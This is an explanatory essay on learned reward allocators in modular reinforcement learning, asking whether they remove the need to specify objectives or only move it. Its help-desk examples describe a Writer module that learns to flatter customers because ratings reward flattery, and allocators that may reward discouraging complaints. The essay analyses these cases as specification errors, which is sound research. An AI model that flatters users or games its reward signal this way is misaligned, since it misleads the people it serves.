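# Does a learned reward allocator remove the need to specify objectives, or only move it?

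## What is a learned reward allocator?

A learned reward allocator is a model that turns one result for a whole AI system into a separate reward for each of the system's parts. The idea comes from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which a program observes a situation, picks an action and receives a number, the reward, that it uses to improve. Samejima, Doya and Kawato (2003), in *Inter-module credit assignment in modular reinforcement learning*, describe the aim as finding a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that collects as much reward as possible over time. Rewards that come later usually count for less than those that come sooner.

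A reward scores an outcome without identifying its cause. If a program takes fifty actions and then gets a bad score, perhaps only one of them was at fault. Credit assignment means working out which actions, or which parts of a system, were responsible for a result. The essay *The Credit Assignment Problem* defines it more broadly, as the problem of turning feedback into improvements in strategy, and gives the example of a company with low profits. The managers can act on the profit figure only because they know enough about the business to trace it to a cause, such as weak sales or high production costs.

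Programs that use language models face this problem over many steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of credit assignment for language models, puts a typical task for an AI agent at ten to more than a hundred turns. If the whole run gets one grade, a wrong step at turn 3 gets the same penalty as dozens of sound steps after it.

Splitting a system into modules, parts that each learn from their own reward, means that credit has to be assigned to the right module as well as the right moment. Designers still split systems because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the number of variables that describe them, so a single learner soon has too much to explore. Modules are also easier to reuse. Rothkopf and Ballard (2010), in *Credit assignment in multiple goal embodied visuomotor behavior*, imagine someone who is late for the bus and has to dress, gather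 her things and run down the street without hitting anyone. A module for avoiding pedestrians will be useful on many other occasions, in combination with other modules, provided the system knows what that module is worth. For language models, Qi, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Economy of Minds*, mention the more practical reasons that a single model can hold only so much text at once and may have access to only some of the tools.

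### Three ways to reward two modules

A company's help desk might have two modules, both language models that are still learning. The Searcher reads a customer's question and gathers documents: manuals, policy pages, records of old cases. The Writer receives the question and those documents and writes the answer. Suppose a customer asks whether she can return a kettle she bought in a sale. The Searcher should find the page on sale items, and the Writer should read it correctly and tell her what it means for her kettle. Afterwards the company can observe one result for the pair, which is whether she got a good answer. Park, Cho and Lee (2026) train a real system of this kind in *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training*. Its searcher keeps querying until it judges its evidence sufficient, and its generator answers from whatever the searcher hands over.

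The designers could write an objective for each module by hand. The Searcher would earn reward for documents that human labellers have marked as relevant, and the Writer for answers that are correct and clear. Each module then gets feedback on its own job. But two sensible objectives may not produce a good help desk. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Retrieval-Augmented Generation through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, point out that developers often train retrieval modules on human relevance labels, although highly relevant documents do not always lead to accurate answers. Park and colleagues had a related problem. When they rewarded their searcher only for finding sufficient evidence, the searching improved fast, but the generator got little better at using what the searcher found.

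Both modules could instead receive the same overall score. Chen and colleagues do roughly this with three modules, one that rewrites the question, one that selects documents and one that answers. All three learn from the overlap between the final answer and a reference answer, apart from small penalties for faults such as a reply that is too long. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation as a Cooperative Decision-Making Problem* (2026) applies the same idea to a module that ranks documents and a module that writes.

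With a shared reward, nobody has to define good search, but modules can be penalized for each other's mistakes. If the Searcher finds the right page about the kettle and the Writer misreads it, both receive a penalty. If the Searcher finds nothing useful, the Writer receives a penalty for a question it could not have answered. *Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (2026) uses the term "credit conflation" for the first problem, in which finding good evidence earns credit only to the extent that the final answer is right. A module can also free-ride, collecting the shared reward while contributing almost nothing.

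Learning from a shared score is still possible. A learner can credit a reward to every action that came before it, and over enough repetitions the good actions still end up with more credit, because undeserved praise and blame tend to cancel out. As *The Credit Assignment Problem* explains, this makes the signal much noisier, so learning takes more trials.

In the remaining arrangement, a reward allocator takes in a record of what happened and the overall score, and gives each module a module reward, the number that module learns from. In the case of the misread page, a good allocator would give the Writer a low module reward and the Searcher a high one, even though the customer got a wrong answer.

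### Kinds of allocator

The simplest allocators are fixed formulas. A common one, the difference reward, is the overall score minus the score the system would have had if the module had done something standard or nothing. To find the Searcher's reward for the kettle question, the designers could run the Writer again with no documents and subtract the second score from the first. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, averages a module's contribution over every order in which the modules could have joined the team. With two modules, the Searcher's Shapley value is the average of what it adds alone and what it adds when the Writer is already present. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) combines a Shapley-based share for each agent with a score given to all agents and a reward for efficient tool use.

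Such formulas depend on answers to what-if questions, and *The Trace Is the State* (2026) describes two ways to get them. Developers can fit a model that predicts how much an alternative message would have been worth, or they can substitute the alternative message, let the rest of the team run to the end and observe the score.

A prompted language model can divide the reward instead. In LLM-MCA, a method Zhang describes, a language model reads the full history of the agents' interaction and writes an assessment of each one's contribution, which the method then converts into numbers. Another method, QLLM, uses the language model only once, to write a short program that computes the shares, and then applies that fixed program to every run.

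A trained network can learn how to divide the reward. Zhang's survey includes SPA-RL, in which a small network estimates after each step how far the task has progressed, on a scale from 0 to 1. Each step's credit is the rise in the estimate. Training pushes the last estimate towards the final reward, so if the estimates start at zero, the credits add up to about that reward. SPA-RL divides one agent's reward among its steps, but the same method would also work for the help desk. The Searcher would get credit for the rise after the documents arrive, and the Writer would get credit for the rise after the answer.

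A trained allocator can also add to rewards that the modules already have. *Incentive Design for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives each agent an extra reward on top of its original one, and trains in two loops, a method called bilevel optimisation. In one loop, the agents learn from their combined rewards. In the other, the allocator adjusts the extra rewards to raise a separate, higher-level objective, minus a penalty for the extra rewards themselves.

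The last kind of allocator is a market, which has no central divider. The modules pay one another in a currency that exists only inside the program. At the help desk, the Writer would buy documents from the Searcher, receive the overall score and keep the difference. A Searcher that delivered useless documents would eventually get a low price for them.

Only some of these mechanisms learn to allocate reward. The trained network is the clear example of a learned reward allocator, because developers change how it divides credit by training it, or selecting it from several candidates, on a score for the whole system, called the top-level signal. A formula stays as written. A prompted language model has already been trained on other data, and the help desk's results will not change how it divides credit unless someone trains it further. In a market, the payment rule is fixed, but the prices result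 from the modules' own learning.

### From rules that pay each other to teams of language models

The market is the oldest of these designs. *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* (Holland, 1985) describes systems of many simple if-then rules that react to one another's messages. Each rule has a strength, a running estimate of how useful it is. When several rules fit the current messages, they compete. Each bids a small fraction of its strength, and rules with more specific conditions bid a larger fraction. A winning rule loses the strength it bid, and the rules whose messages activated it share that amount. When the system receives a reward from its environment, the rules active at that moment divide it equally.

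Suppose rule A sets up the situation in which rule B can act, and B's action brings the payoff. On the first run, only B gains from the payoff. On the second run, B is stronger and bids more, and A collects the larger bid. Credit moves back one step with each repetition, so a rule that acts *n* steps before the payoff gets credit only after about *n* repetitions. This is slow, but no part of the system needs to keep a record of the whole sequence. Holland proposed to shorten the delay with general rules that stay active throughout a plan. The scheme proved vulnerable to parasites, which are rules that collect payments without contributing anything.

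Samejima and colleagues extended the idea to larger modules in 2003. Some earlier methods had relied on the designer to define the sub-tasks beforehand, and one of them, MAXQ, needed well-designed "pseudo rewards" for those sub-tasks to reach the best overall policy. Their "modular reward" adds to the actual reward an imaginary one for passing the task to a suitable module, which increases with the receiving module's expected reward. They tested it on a simulated hunter that chased four kinds of target in a fixed order and earned a reward only for catching the fourth. With only local rewards, the modules for the first three targets would have had just a small penalty for each move to learn from. Modular rewards passed the value of the last catch back to them. The system approached the best policy faster than a version that split the overall prediction error according to each module's responsibility.

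In *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Kaushik and colleagues (2020) designed an economy of agents that bid for the right to act on the current state of a task. The winner pays the second-highest bid, changes the state and sells the result at the next auction. Its profit is any reward from the environment plus the next winning bid, slightly discounted, minus the price it paid. They proved that if every agent has an exact copy to compete with, it is a Nash equilibrium for each agent to bid the true long-run value of its action, meaning that no agent gains by changing only its own bid. Together, those bids yield the best policy for the whole system. Chang and colleagues compare ordinary training to a command economy, where all credit is assigned through one central objective. In their market, credit emerges from trades, though they add that "ultimately currency is grounded in the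 reward".

Language models have since replaced the simple agents. In Qi and colleagues' economy, agents with different instructions pay their predecessors, go bankrupt or multiply. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) builds directly on Holland and on Chang and colleagues, but drops the exact copies, because an agent that competes with its own copy makes no profit. The paper also notes that most present systems instead have one central controller that plans the work and must assign the credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) cites a company report of up to 300 sub-agents under one controller.

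### Removal, reduction and relocation

An allocator is attractive to designers even at the small help desk. Without one, they have to decide what good search is, what good writing is and how to weigh any extra incentives against the overall score. They may have to decide again later because, as Park and colleagues observe, which evidence is useful depends on what the generator can currently use. A third module, such as a translator, would need its own objective. An allocator is supposed to work out the module rewards from a top-level signal the designers supply, and to keep those rewards up to date. Qi and colleagues hope for something similar in their market, where people would design incentives and the agents would coordinate without anyone engineering it.

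Whether this frees people from specifying what they want depends on what counts as specifying. The intended goal is what the designers or users want, whether or not any signal captures it. At the help desk, the goal might be for customers to get true and usable answers. Specification is everything people must supply to direct training toward that goal, including the signals, the data, the rubrics for graders and the limits on what the system may do.

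Now suppose that the company builds its help desk twice, with the same intended goal and the same standard of service. The first version has hand-written objectives for the Searcher and the Writer, and the second has an allocator. There are three possible fates for the work of specification:

- Removal: the second version no longer needs it. The modules come to serve the intended goal although nobody has supplied a signal, data, rubrics or limits for that purpose.
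- Reduction: the second version still needs it, but less of it in total.
- Relocation: the second version needs the same amount in another place. The hours that went into defining good search now go, for example, into defining a good answer for the top-level signal.

The total has to include whatever the allocator requires. Otherwise, dropping the module objectives would seem to remove the need to specify objectives even if the work had only moved to the allocator. The total should also measure work rather than length. "Was the customer helped?" fits on one line, but the company may have to decide a great many cases before it can use that question to correctly score a polite answer that is wrong, or a correct refusal that annoys the customer.

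## What trains the allocator?

An untrained allocator divides credit more or less at random. If the company's second help desk is to work, something has to push the allocator towards module rewards that make the Searcher and the Writer better at their jobs. The argument that specification has only moved starts from this fact. It has four premises:

1. Some signal selects a learned allocator. Training, or a choice among candidates, favours the allocators that do well on it.
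2. Someone has to choose that signal, or accept one that already exists.
3. The module rewards inherit the signal's errors.
4. Getting the signal right is as hard as writing the module objectives would have been.

Suppose the company scores its help desk by how many customers click "solved" at the end of a chat. A confident guess about the kettle probably gets more clicks than an honest "I can't tell from this page". An allocator trained to increase clicks will then tend to reward the Writer for confident guesses. Nobody wrote an objective that favours guessing, but someone did choose clicks as the measure, which was a bad choice.

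Premises 1 to 3 are enough to show that a learned allocator does not remove the need to specify objectives. The allocator has a training signal, people are responsible for that signal, and choosing it carelessly does damage. (Without premise 3, choosing the signal would be a formality, and nobody would count it as specification.) But these premises do not establish how much work specification takes. The company might reduce the work by writing a good score for the whole help desk in a week, when the two module objectives would have taken three months. Concluding that the work has only moved also requires premise 4, the claim about difficulty, which is the subject of most of the dispute.

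Premise 1 is close to true by definition. Learning changes a model's parameters in a particular direction, and whatever determines that direction is the signal. The signal doesn't have to be the whole system's score. SPA-RL's progress estimator, for example, learns from its own prediction error, but something else still has to supply the final reward it predicts. An allocator could also learn to copy human judgements about who deserved the credit. The premise doesn't cover fixed formulas, though one of these, the difference reward, still needs an overall score from the designers.

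Premise 2 is less obvious, since an allocator might learn from something nobody had to pick. The best place to look for such a case is research on learned rewards, where researchers have been replacing hand-written rewards with rewards found by search since at least 2009.

### The designer's reward and the agent's reward

Reinforcement learning works in the same way wherever the rewards come from. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, saw this as a gap and proposed to treat the reward function itself as the thing to search for. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, write the search as an equation:

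$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in R_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(E)} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A), E \rangle} \{ F(h) \}$$

Here *A* is a learning agent and *R_A* is the set of reward functions it could use. *E* is an environment drawn from a distribution *P*, and *h* is the history that results when the agent spends its lifetime in that environment, learning from the reward function *r_A*. The fitness function *F* assigns each history a number. The equation describes a search for the reward function with the highest average fitness. A second search is nested inside it, because within each lifetime the agent looks for behaviour that earns reward.

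*The Optimal Reward Problem* (Sorg, 2011) describes the same problem from the agent designer's point of view. A designer reward function evaluates the agent, and a separate agent reward function guides its learning. Usually one function does both. Separating them helps if the agent is "bounded", meaning that it has limits that keep it from fully maximizing the designer's reward. For example, a chess program rewarded only for winning has little feedback to learn from. An extra reward for taking the opponent's queen may help it learn, even though the designer cares only about winning.

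The 2009 experiments show how far the two rewards can differ. In one, the agent lived in a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for each time step it was not hungry. Water added nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent could not eat. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. Every function that beat the best purely fitness-based reward penalized thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, because agents that got too much reward for quenching their thirst did not eat enough.

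In the later article, the agent had to open a box and eat the food inside at once, before it escaped. In one version, no food appeared for the first 10,000 of 20,000 steps. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent −0.01 when a box was half open and −0.05 otherwise. Agents therefore spent the steps without food opening boxes, and had already learned how to get the food when it appeared.

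The search worked out how large a penalty for thirst should be and found that opening empty boxes was worth encouraging, which saved the researchers real work. But they still had to choose eating as the measure of fitness, and they chose the candidate reward functions. In the box experiment, they let the reward depend on whether each box was open. Otherwise, no candidate could have encouraged opening them. The 2009 paper presents its framework as doing without a pre-defined external reward. That is accurate for the agent, but the fitness function serves as such a reward for the outer search.

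Sorg acknowledges that designers often don't fully understand their own preferences. Someone who rewards a self-driving car for arriving and punishes it for crashing may find it driving on the shoulder, because the reward didn't penalize that. Finding out what designers want is a separate problem, called preference elicitation, and Sorg assumes for the dissertation that they already know. Solving the optimal reward problem therefore serves a given objective better, but doesn't address whether that objective is the right one.

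### What the designer supplies in J(η)

Trying out thousands of reward functions one by one is slow. *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) replaced the search with gradients, which indicate how a small change to each parameter would affect the result. The method improved learning in all 15 Atari games tried and in four of five simulated control tasks with delayed rewards. Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, then extended the method from a single task to many lifetimes of learning. They train a reward function with parameters η to maximize

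$$J(\eta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, G^{\text{life}}(\tau) \,\big] \quad \text{with } \mathcal{T} \sim p(\mathcal{T}), \;\; \theta_0 \sim \Theta, \;\; \tau \sim p_\eta(\cdot \mid \theta_0)$$

The terms are as follows:

- *G*^life is the lifetime return, the discounted sum of all the extrinsic rewards that the agent collects from the start of its training to the end. Extrinsic rewards are the ones that define the task. The designer supplies them, and also decides when a lifetime ends and how steeply to discount.
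- *p*(𝒯) is the distribution of tasks, also from the designer. Each lifetime draws one.
- Θ is the distribution of starting policies. Here every lifetime begins with a new, random policy θ₀.
- *p*_η(τ | θ₀) is the probability of a lifetime history τ, which records everything the agent observes, does and receives. The reward function has its effect here, because it changes what the agent learns and so what it does later. The probability also depends on the agent's learning rule, which the designer picks.
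- η selects one reward function from a family. Zheng and colleagues chose the family: recurrent neural networks that read the whole lifetime history, including the extrinsic rewards received so far.

Training is bilevel. In the inner loop the agent changes its policy using only the learned reward, called the intrinsic reward. In the outer loop the following gradient adjusts the reward function:

$$\nabla_\eta J = \mathbb{E} \big[\, \nabla_\eta \theta_t \;\cdot\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t; \theta_t) \;\cdot\; G_t^{\text{life}} \,\big]$$

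The leftmost factor measures how a small change in the reward function would have changed the agent's policy parameters. The middle factor measures how those parameters affect the probability of the action the agent took. The last is the extrinsic return from that point on. Their product pushes η towards rewards that teach the agent to take actions with good extrinsic results. A lifetime can contain thousands of policy updates, too many to trace back through, so Zheng and colleagues trace the effect through only five updates and train a second network to estimate the rest of the return.

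*Learning Intrinsic Rewards as a Bi-Level Optimization Problem* compares learning an intrinsic reward to tuning an ordinary machine learning model. The intrinsic reward is like the training loss, the error a model reduces as it learns. The extrinsic reward is like the validation loss, the error on separate data that engineers use to choose between settings. Software can choose the settings automatically, but someone still has to provide the validation data.

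This is a strong form of delegation, since the policy never learns directly from the extrinsic reward. But the extrinsic reward is still the quantity to maximize in the equation, and it is also an input to the reward network.

At the help desk, the lifetime return would be the total score over a period of training, and the tasks would be a sample of customers' questions. The starting policies would be the language models the company begins with, and the family of reward functions would determine what the allocator can observe and how it can respond. Each of these can go wrong separately. If the sample contains no disputes about refunds, the allocator gets no training in who deserves credit for settling one.

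### Four grid worlds

Zheng and colleagues tested the method in four small grid worlds. They updated each reward function 200,000 times, running 64 lifetimes in parallel. They then used the finished function to train new agents and averaged the results over 30 runs. For comparison, they trained other agents directly on the extrinsic reward, some with a bonus for visiting places they had rarely been.

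| World | Task | Episodes per lifetime | Result with the learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | Find an invisible goal that stays in one place for the whole lifetime | 200 | Faster learning than with the extrinsic reward or the bonus |
| Random ABC | Choose among objects worth −1 to 1 (A), −0.5 to 0 (B) and 0 to 0.5 (C) | 50 | Near-optimal: agents tried A and C, then kept to the better one |
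| Key-Box | The same, but A, B and C are boxes that need a key | 5,000 | Near-optimal; agents with only the extrinsic reward never learned to open a box |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C are worth 1 and −1 and swap every 250 episodes; B is worth −0.5 | 1,000 | Quick recovery after each swap |

In the last of these worlds, the learned reward turned negative a few episodes before a swap. This made the agent's choices less fixed, so it adapted sooner. Zheng and colleagues found that the learned rewards also worked for agents with reversed movement controls and for agents with a different learning algorithm. On the original tasks, however, RL², which transfers a trained policy instead of a reward, did better.

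These are toy worlds from 2020, and nobody could reasonably dispute what counted as success in them. The results are good evidence that a learned reward can teach things its designers never wrote down, such as fetching a key first, but they provide no evidence about goals that people find hard to state.

Another comparison by Zheng and colleagues does bear on premise 2. They trained reward functions on the return from a single episode, without changing the tasks or their extrinsic rewards. Training on the lifetime return worked better in three of the four worlds. With a single-episode return, visiting a bad object only lowers the score, even if the agent learns something from it that helps for the rest of its life. Zheng and colleagues note that other objectives are possible, such as the return of the final episode, depending on what one means by a good reward function. So even when a task's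 rewards are already specified, someone has to decide how to add them up, and here that decision affected what the agents learned.

### A learned reward for every module

The same two loops can train a team. Du, Han and colleagues (2019), in *LIIR*, worked with battle games in StarCraft II, in which several agents cooperate and receive only one reward for the team. Their method learns a separate intrinsic reward function for each agent. That reward enters the agent's own critic, a network that estimates how well things are going for it, and the critic guides changes to the agent's policy. The outer loop then adjusts the reward functions to raise the team's expected total reward. In simplified form, if θ_i(η) is the policy that agent *i* learns when the reward functions have parameters η, the problem is

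$$\max_{\eta} \; J^{\text{team}}\big(\theta_1(\eta), \ldots, \theta_n(\eta)\big)$$

If we treat the agents as modules, the learned functions together make up a reward allocator, though the rewards they assign don't have to add up to the team's reward. Du and colleagues used the team's reward as the top-level signal in the outer loop to keep the objective consistent with the original problem. Nobody has to write a reward for each unit in the battle, which saves considerable work, but the team's reward still comes from the game.

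Later methods changed how the learned and given rewards combine. *AIIR-MIX* (2023) mixes them with a network, whereas earlier work added them. *Learning Individual Intrinsic Reward in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) brings in human expertise and describes an adjustable weight that balances the team's reward against the individual ones. An experiment in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compared four combinations of rewards, all of which included the extrinsic one. The researchers set the weights by trying a grid of values.

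### Learning without a given reward

Some work comes closer to doing without a given reward. In *How Should an Agent Practice?*, Rajendran, Lewis and colleagues (2020) alternate "matches", in which the agent receives the task reward, with practice, in which it learns from an intrinsic reward instead of the task reward. In their simplest test, an agent in a corridor of eight cells earned a point in matches each time it carried trash from the left end to the bin on the right. It practised for three episodes before each match. For a new agent, the learned practice reward was higher towards the bin. After 200 matches, when the agent could reliably make one delivery, the reward was highest for being back at the left end without trash, which it needed to learn next.

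Nobody wrote that sequence of lessons, but the algorithm improves the practice reward by estimating how each change would affect the match score. Without matches, it would have no basis for choosing one kind of practice over another.

*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) includes a method for an agent to design its own rewards during training, without an expert. These rewards are meant to speed up learning on a task that already has a reward function.

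*Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) shows that a second loop can take over the designer's job of weighting different rewards. The designer writes a simple primary reward, such as one point for reaching a goal, and can add rough hints, such as a reward for getting closer. The inner loop trains the agent on a blend of the two. The outer loop adjusts the blend using only the primary reward and a term that favours prompt feedback. If a hint misleads the agent, the outer loop can cut that hint's weight to zero.

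The hints no longer have to be right, which does reduce the work, but the primary reward still does. Gupta and colleagues call a hint misspecified if adding it to the primary reward can make a different behaviour optimal. That definition doesn't cover an error in the primary reward itself, and the outer loop has nothing to compare the primary reward with.

The most ambitious recent case concerns the learning rule rather than the reward. In DiscoRL, published in *Nature*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind replaced the hand-written formulas of reinforcement learning with a neural network, the meta-network. It takes an agent's predictions and the rewards from the agent's environment, and computes the error that the agent should reduce. The meta-network starts out random, so its output is useless at first. A large population of agents learns from that output, each in its own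 environment, and their performance determines how the meta-network is adjusted.

Oh and colleagues trained one version of the DiscoRL learning rule on 57 Atari games, and it worked on two sets of unfamiliar environments without further adjustment. They trained a second version on those environments as well, then tested both on Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban. DiscoRL matched or beat the best existing rules on several benchmarks. It also came to use predictions whose meaning no one had defined beforehand. People therefore no longer have to write the learning rule, but every environment still comes with a reward. The choice of environments also matters, because the rule improved as their number and variety increased.

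*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) compares twelve families of methods for adjusting rewards during training. Classical reward shaping adds helpful rewards to those of the task, but evaluation is still based on the original objective. Other families depart further from this pattern, including one that learns the reward from people's preferences. It can do without a written reward function, but people have to supply the preferences.

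Each of these methods relies on a given reward, human judgement, or both. This supports premise 2, though less strongly than one might expect from the number of examples, because many of the experiments used games or grid worlds. These come with a score, so the researchers had little reason to try anything else.

### Criteria that nobody wrote

A critic of premise 2 can point to processes that seem to need no author. Prices form in markets without anyone setting them. In self-play, a program improves by playing against copies of itself, with no teacher. Natural selection produced animals with elaborate reward systems, and nobody wrote an objective for it.

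Natural selection, the best of these examples, shows that a selection process can exist without anyone choosing its criterion. Computer versions are different. In the experiments with food and boxes, fitness went up by one when the agent ate because the researchers chose that rule. Singh and colleagues remark that they could just as well have based fitness on procreation. Designers who let the criterion emerge from an evolutionary process are still accepting whatever emerges.

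Self-play relies on the rules of the game to determine who has won. In chess, winning is also what the designer wants. No such rules exist for answering a question about a kettle. If two versions of the help desk are to compete, the company has to say what counts as winning, so it still has to decide what a good answer is.

A market may set prices without a central allocator, but its modules survive by earning more than they pay, and the money has to come from outside the market. In the auctions of Chang and colleagues, it came from the environment's reward. *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* removes the central allocator in another way, by having agents learn to reward one another. Each agent that gives rewards still needs its own extrinsic objective, because it adjusts what it gives according to how the recipient's later behaviour affects that objective.

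A criterion can also take effect without anyone noticing. Suppose the company lets each branch run a different version of the help desk, and managers drop the versions that cause trouble. After a year, the surviving allocators are those whose modules produced few complaints. Some may have rewarded good answers, and others answers that made complaining seem pointless. Nobody wrote down "minimize complaints", but the managers selected allocators much as they would have with a written score.

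An unwritten criterion might happen to match the intended goal. The company would then get what it wanted without having specified anything, so premise 2 does not make removal strictly impossible. But nothing in the process makes a match likely, and the company could check for one only by comparing the help desk's answers with what it wants. It would have to decide which answers are good, including in the awkward cases, and change the selection process wherever the help desk's answers differed from those.

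## Can credit be divided without changing the objective?

According to premise 3, module rewards inherit the errors of the top-level signal. This assumes that the allocator passes the signal on intact, which it may not. A badly designed allocator can reward a module for something that lowers the overall score, introducing a fault that was not in the signal.

*Local Responsibility*, a chapter by the AI researcher Marvin Minsky, describes a wholesale store whose owner, Alice, asks her manager, Bill, to increase sales. Bill tells a salesman, Charles, to sell more radios. Charles gets a large order on good terms, but radios are in short supply and the firm can't deliver them. Alice can fairly blame Bill, who should have checked the stock, but it is less clear whether Charles deserves a reward. A local scheme would reward him for doing what Bill asked, while a global scheme would give him nothing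 because the store gained nothing. Minsky thinks the global scheme might eventually teach Charles to check the stock himself, but that it makes learning slower because agents will often get no reward to learn from.

### Factored and learnable rewards

In *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999), Wolpert and Tumer ask what rewards to give the agents in a large system so that the whole system does well, assuming each agent is good at getting its own reward. They call the score for the whole system the world utility, and it is "provided". Their theory covers how to divide a top-level signal, but not how to choose it.

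They want module rewards to have two properties. A reward is factored if it rises exactly when the module's change of action raises the top-level signal. Write *G* for the top-level signal, *g_i* for the reward of module *i*, and *z*₋ᵢ for what all the other modules do. Then for any two actions *a* and *a′* that module *i* could take,

$$g_i(a, z_{-i}) > g_i(a', z_{-i}) \iff G(a, z_{-i}) > G(a', z_{-i})$$

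The original definition uses percentiles. An action's percentile is the share of the module's possible actions that would have done no better, and it must be the same under *g_i* as under *G*.

The other property, learnability, is high when a module's reward depends strongly on what the module itself does and only weakly on what the others do. The shared score is factored because every module's reward is *G*. But in a system with a thousand modules, one module's effect on *G* is hard to distinguish from the effects of the other 999. *A Survey of Collectives* compares this to stock options, which tend to work better in small companies because an employee of a large one can hardly see how her work affects the share price.

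A perfectly learnable reward depends only on the module's own action, and such a reward often can't be factored. Suppose the Searcher can fetch the returns policy in English or in French, and the Writer can work in either language, but the customer gets a good answer only if the two choices match. A reward that depends only on the Searcher's choice always ranks the two pages the same way, so it is wrong for at least one of the Writer's two languages. Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, state more generally that a system usually cannot have rewards that are both fully factored and perfectly learnable for all its members. The exceptions are systems in which each module's ranking of its own actions stays the same whatever the others do.

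### Difference rewards

Designers can still keep a reward factored and make it much easier to learn from. They take the top-level signal and subtract something that the module has no influence over:

$$g_i(z) = G(z) - D(z_{-i})$$

Here *z* is the joint action of all the modules, and *D* is any function of what the others do. The proof that this reward is factored takes one line. If module *i* switches from *a′* to *a* while the others stay as they are, *D* cancels:

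$$g_i(a, z_{-i}) - g_i(a', z_{-i}) = G(a, z_{-i}) - G(a', z_{-i})$$

So the module gains exactly what the system gains. This holds for any *D*, including zero, which leaves the shared score unchanged. The choice of *D* affects how easily the module learns, because a good *D* removes most of the variation in its score that the other modules cause.

Wolpert and Tumer have two main versions of the difference reward. The Wonderful Life Utility compares the module's action with a fixed one, such as doing nothing. The Aristocrat Utility subtracts the average score over all the actions the module might have taken, weighted by how likely it was to take each. Under fairly mild approximations, no other difference reward is more learnable than the Aristocrat Utility. But as the module learns from this reward, its probability of taking each action changes, so the average goes out of date. The Wonderful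 Life Utility avoids this problem because its comparison action never changes.

These choices make a large practical difference. In *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates*, Wolpert, Tumer and Bandari had 20 agents each put one item into a bin, aiming to use as few bins as possible. After 200 steps, agents with the Wonderful Life reward had come within one bin of the best result in 64% of runs, while agents with the shared score never had. In another test, simulated people chose which music formats to use. A reward that compared each person's choice with using every format outperformed one that compared it with using none by more than two orders of magnitude, although both rewards were factored.

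The advantage can also grow with the size of the system. In *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, Tumer and Wolpert gave each agent one inaccurate sensor and let it decide whether to include that sensor in a group, so that the errors would average out. Agents with the shared score struggled to learn. Agents with the Aristocrat reward did best, and with 1,000 agents their results were up to twenty times better than those of a simple search.

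Tumer and Wolpert also point out that factoredness is limited to changes by one module at a time. If every module is doing the best it can given what the others do, no single change will raise *G*, but two modules changing together might. In the example with two languages, suppose French answers would be slightly better than English ones. A help desk that has settled on English will stay there, because either module would spoil the answer by switching alone.

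### Two kinds of error at the help desk

Suppose the help desk now uses customer ratings as its top-level signal. The Searcher can be thorough or quick, and the Writer can be accurate or flattering (telling customers what they want to hear). The table gives each combination's average rating and its true value, which is how well the answers serve the intended goal. The allocator receives the ratings but not the true values. The numbers are invented.

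| Searcher | Writer | Customer rating | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Accurate | 8 | 10 |
| Quick | Accurate | 5 | 6 |
| Thorough | Flattering | 9 | 4 |
| Quick | Flattering | 7 | 2 |

Suppose both modules receive perfect difference rewards, with a quick search and an accurate answer as the standard actions, which earn zero. The Searcher earns 8 − 5 = 3 for being thorough if the Writer is accurate, and 9 − 7 = 2 if the Writer flatters. The Writer earns 9 − 8 = 1 for flattering if the Searcher is thorough, and 7 − 5 = 2 if the Searcher is quick. So the Searcher learns to be thorough and the Writer learns to flatter, whatever the other does. The help desk ends up with a rating of 9, the highest in the table, but a true value of 4, when 10 was available.

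The allocator divided the credit correctly here. The fault was in the ratings, which rank a flattering answer above an accurate one. This is a specification error, meaning that the top-level signal ranks outcomes differently from the intended goal. If the company keeps the same formula but replaces the ratings with the true values, being thorough still raises the Searcher's reward, but flattery now lowers the Writer's reward by 6 points when the Searcher is thorough and by 4 when it is quick. The modules then settle on a thorough search and an accurate answer.

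Suppose instead that the allocator mistakenly rewards the Searcher for speed, perhaps because slow replies happened to get low ratings during the allocator's training. The Searcher becomes quick, while the Writer, whose reward is still correct, keeps flattering. The rating falls to 7 and the true value to 2. This is an allocation error, which means the module rewards lead the system to a lower top-level score than its modules could have reached.

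The company can find the allocation error from the ratings alone, for example by trying a different allocator on half of the chats and seeing the average rise from 7 to 9. That kind of experiment won't reveal the specification error, because the rating is already as high as it can go. To find that error, someone has to read the answers and compare them with what the customers needed to know.

An allocator can easily misassign credit when it has to estimate what would have happened otherwise. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, compute difference rewards directly when they know the reward function. When they don't, they train a network to predict rewards and estimate the differences from its predictions. The one-line proof shows that errors in the estimate of *D* can change the module's ranking of its options only if they vary with the module's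 own action. An error that is the same for every action cancels out, so the module still learns the right thing.

### Fair shares that reward the wrong action

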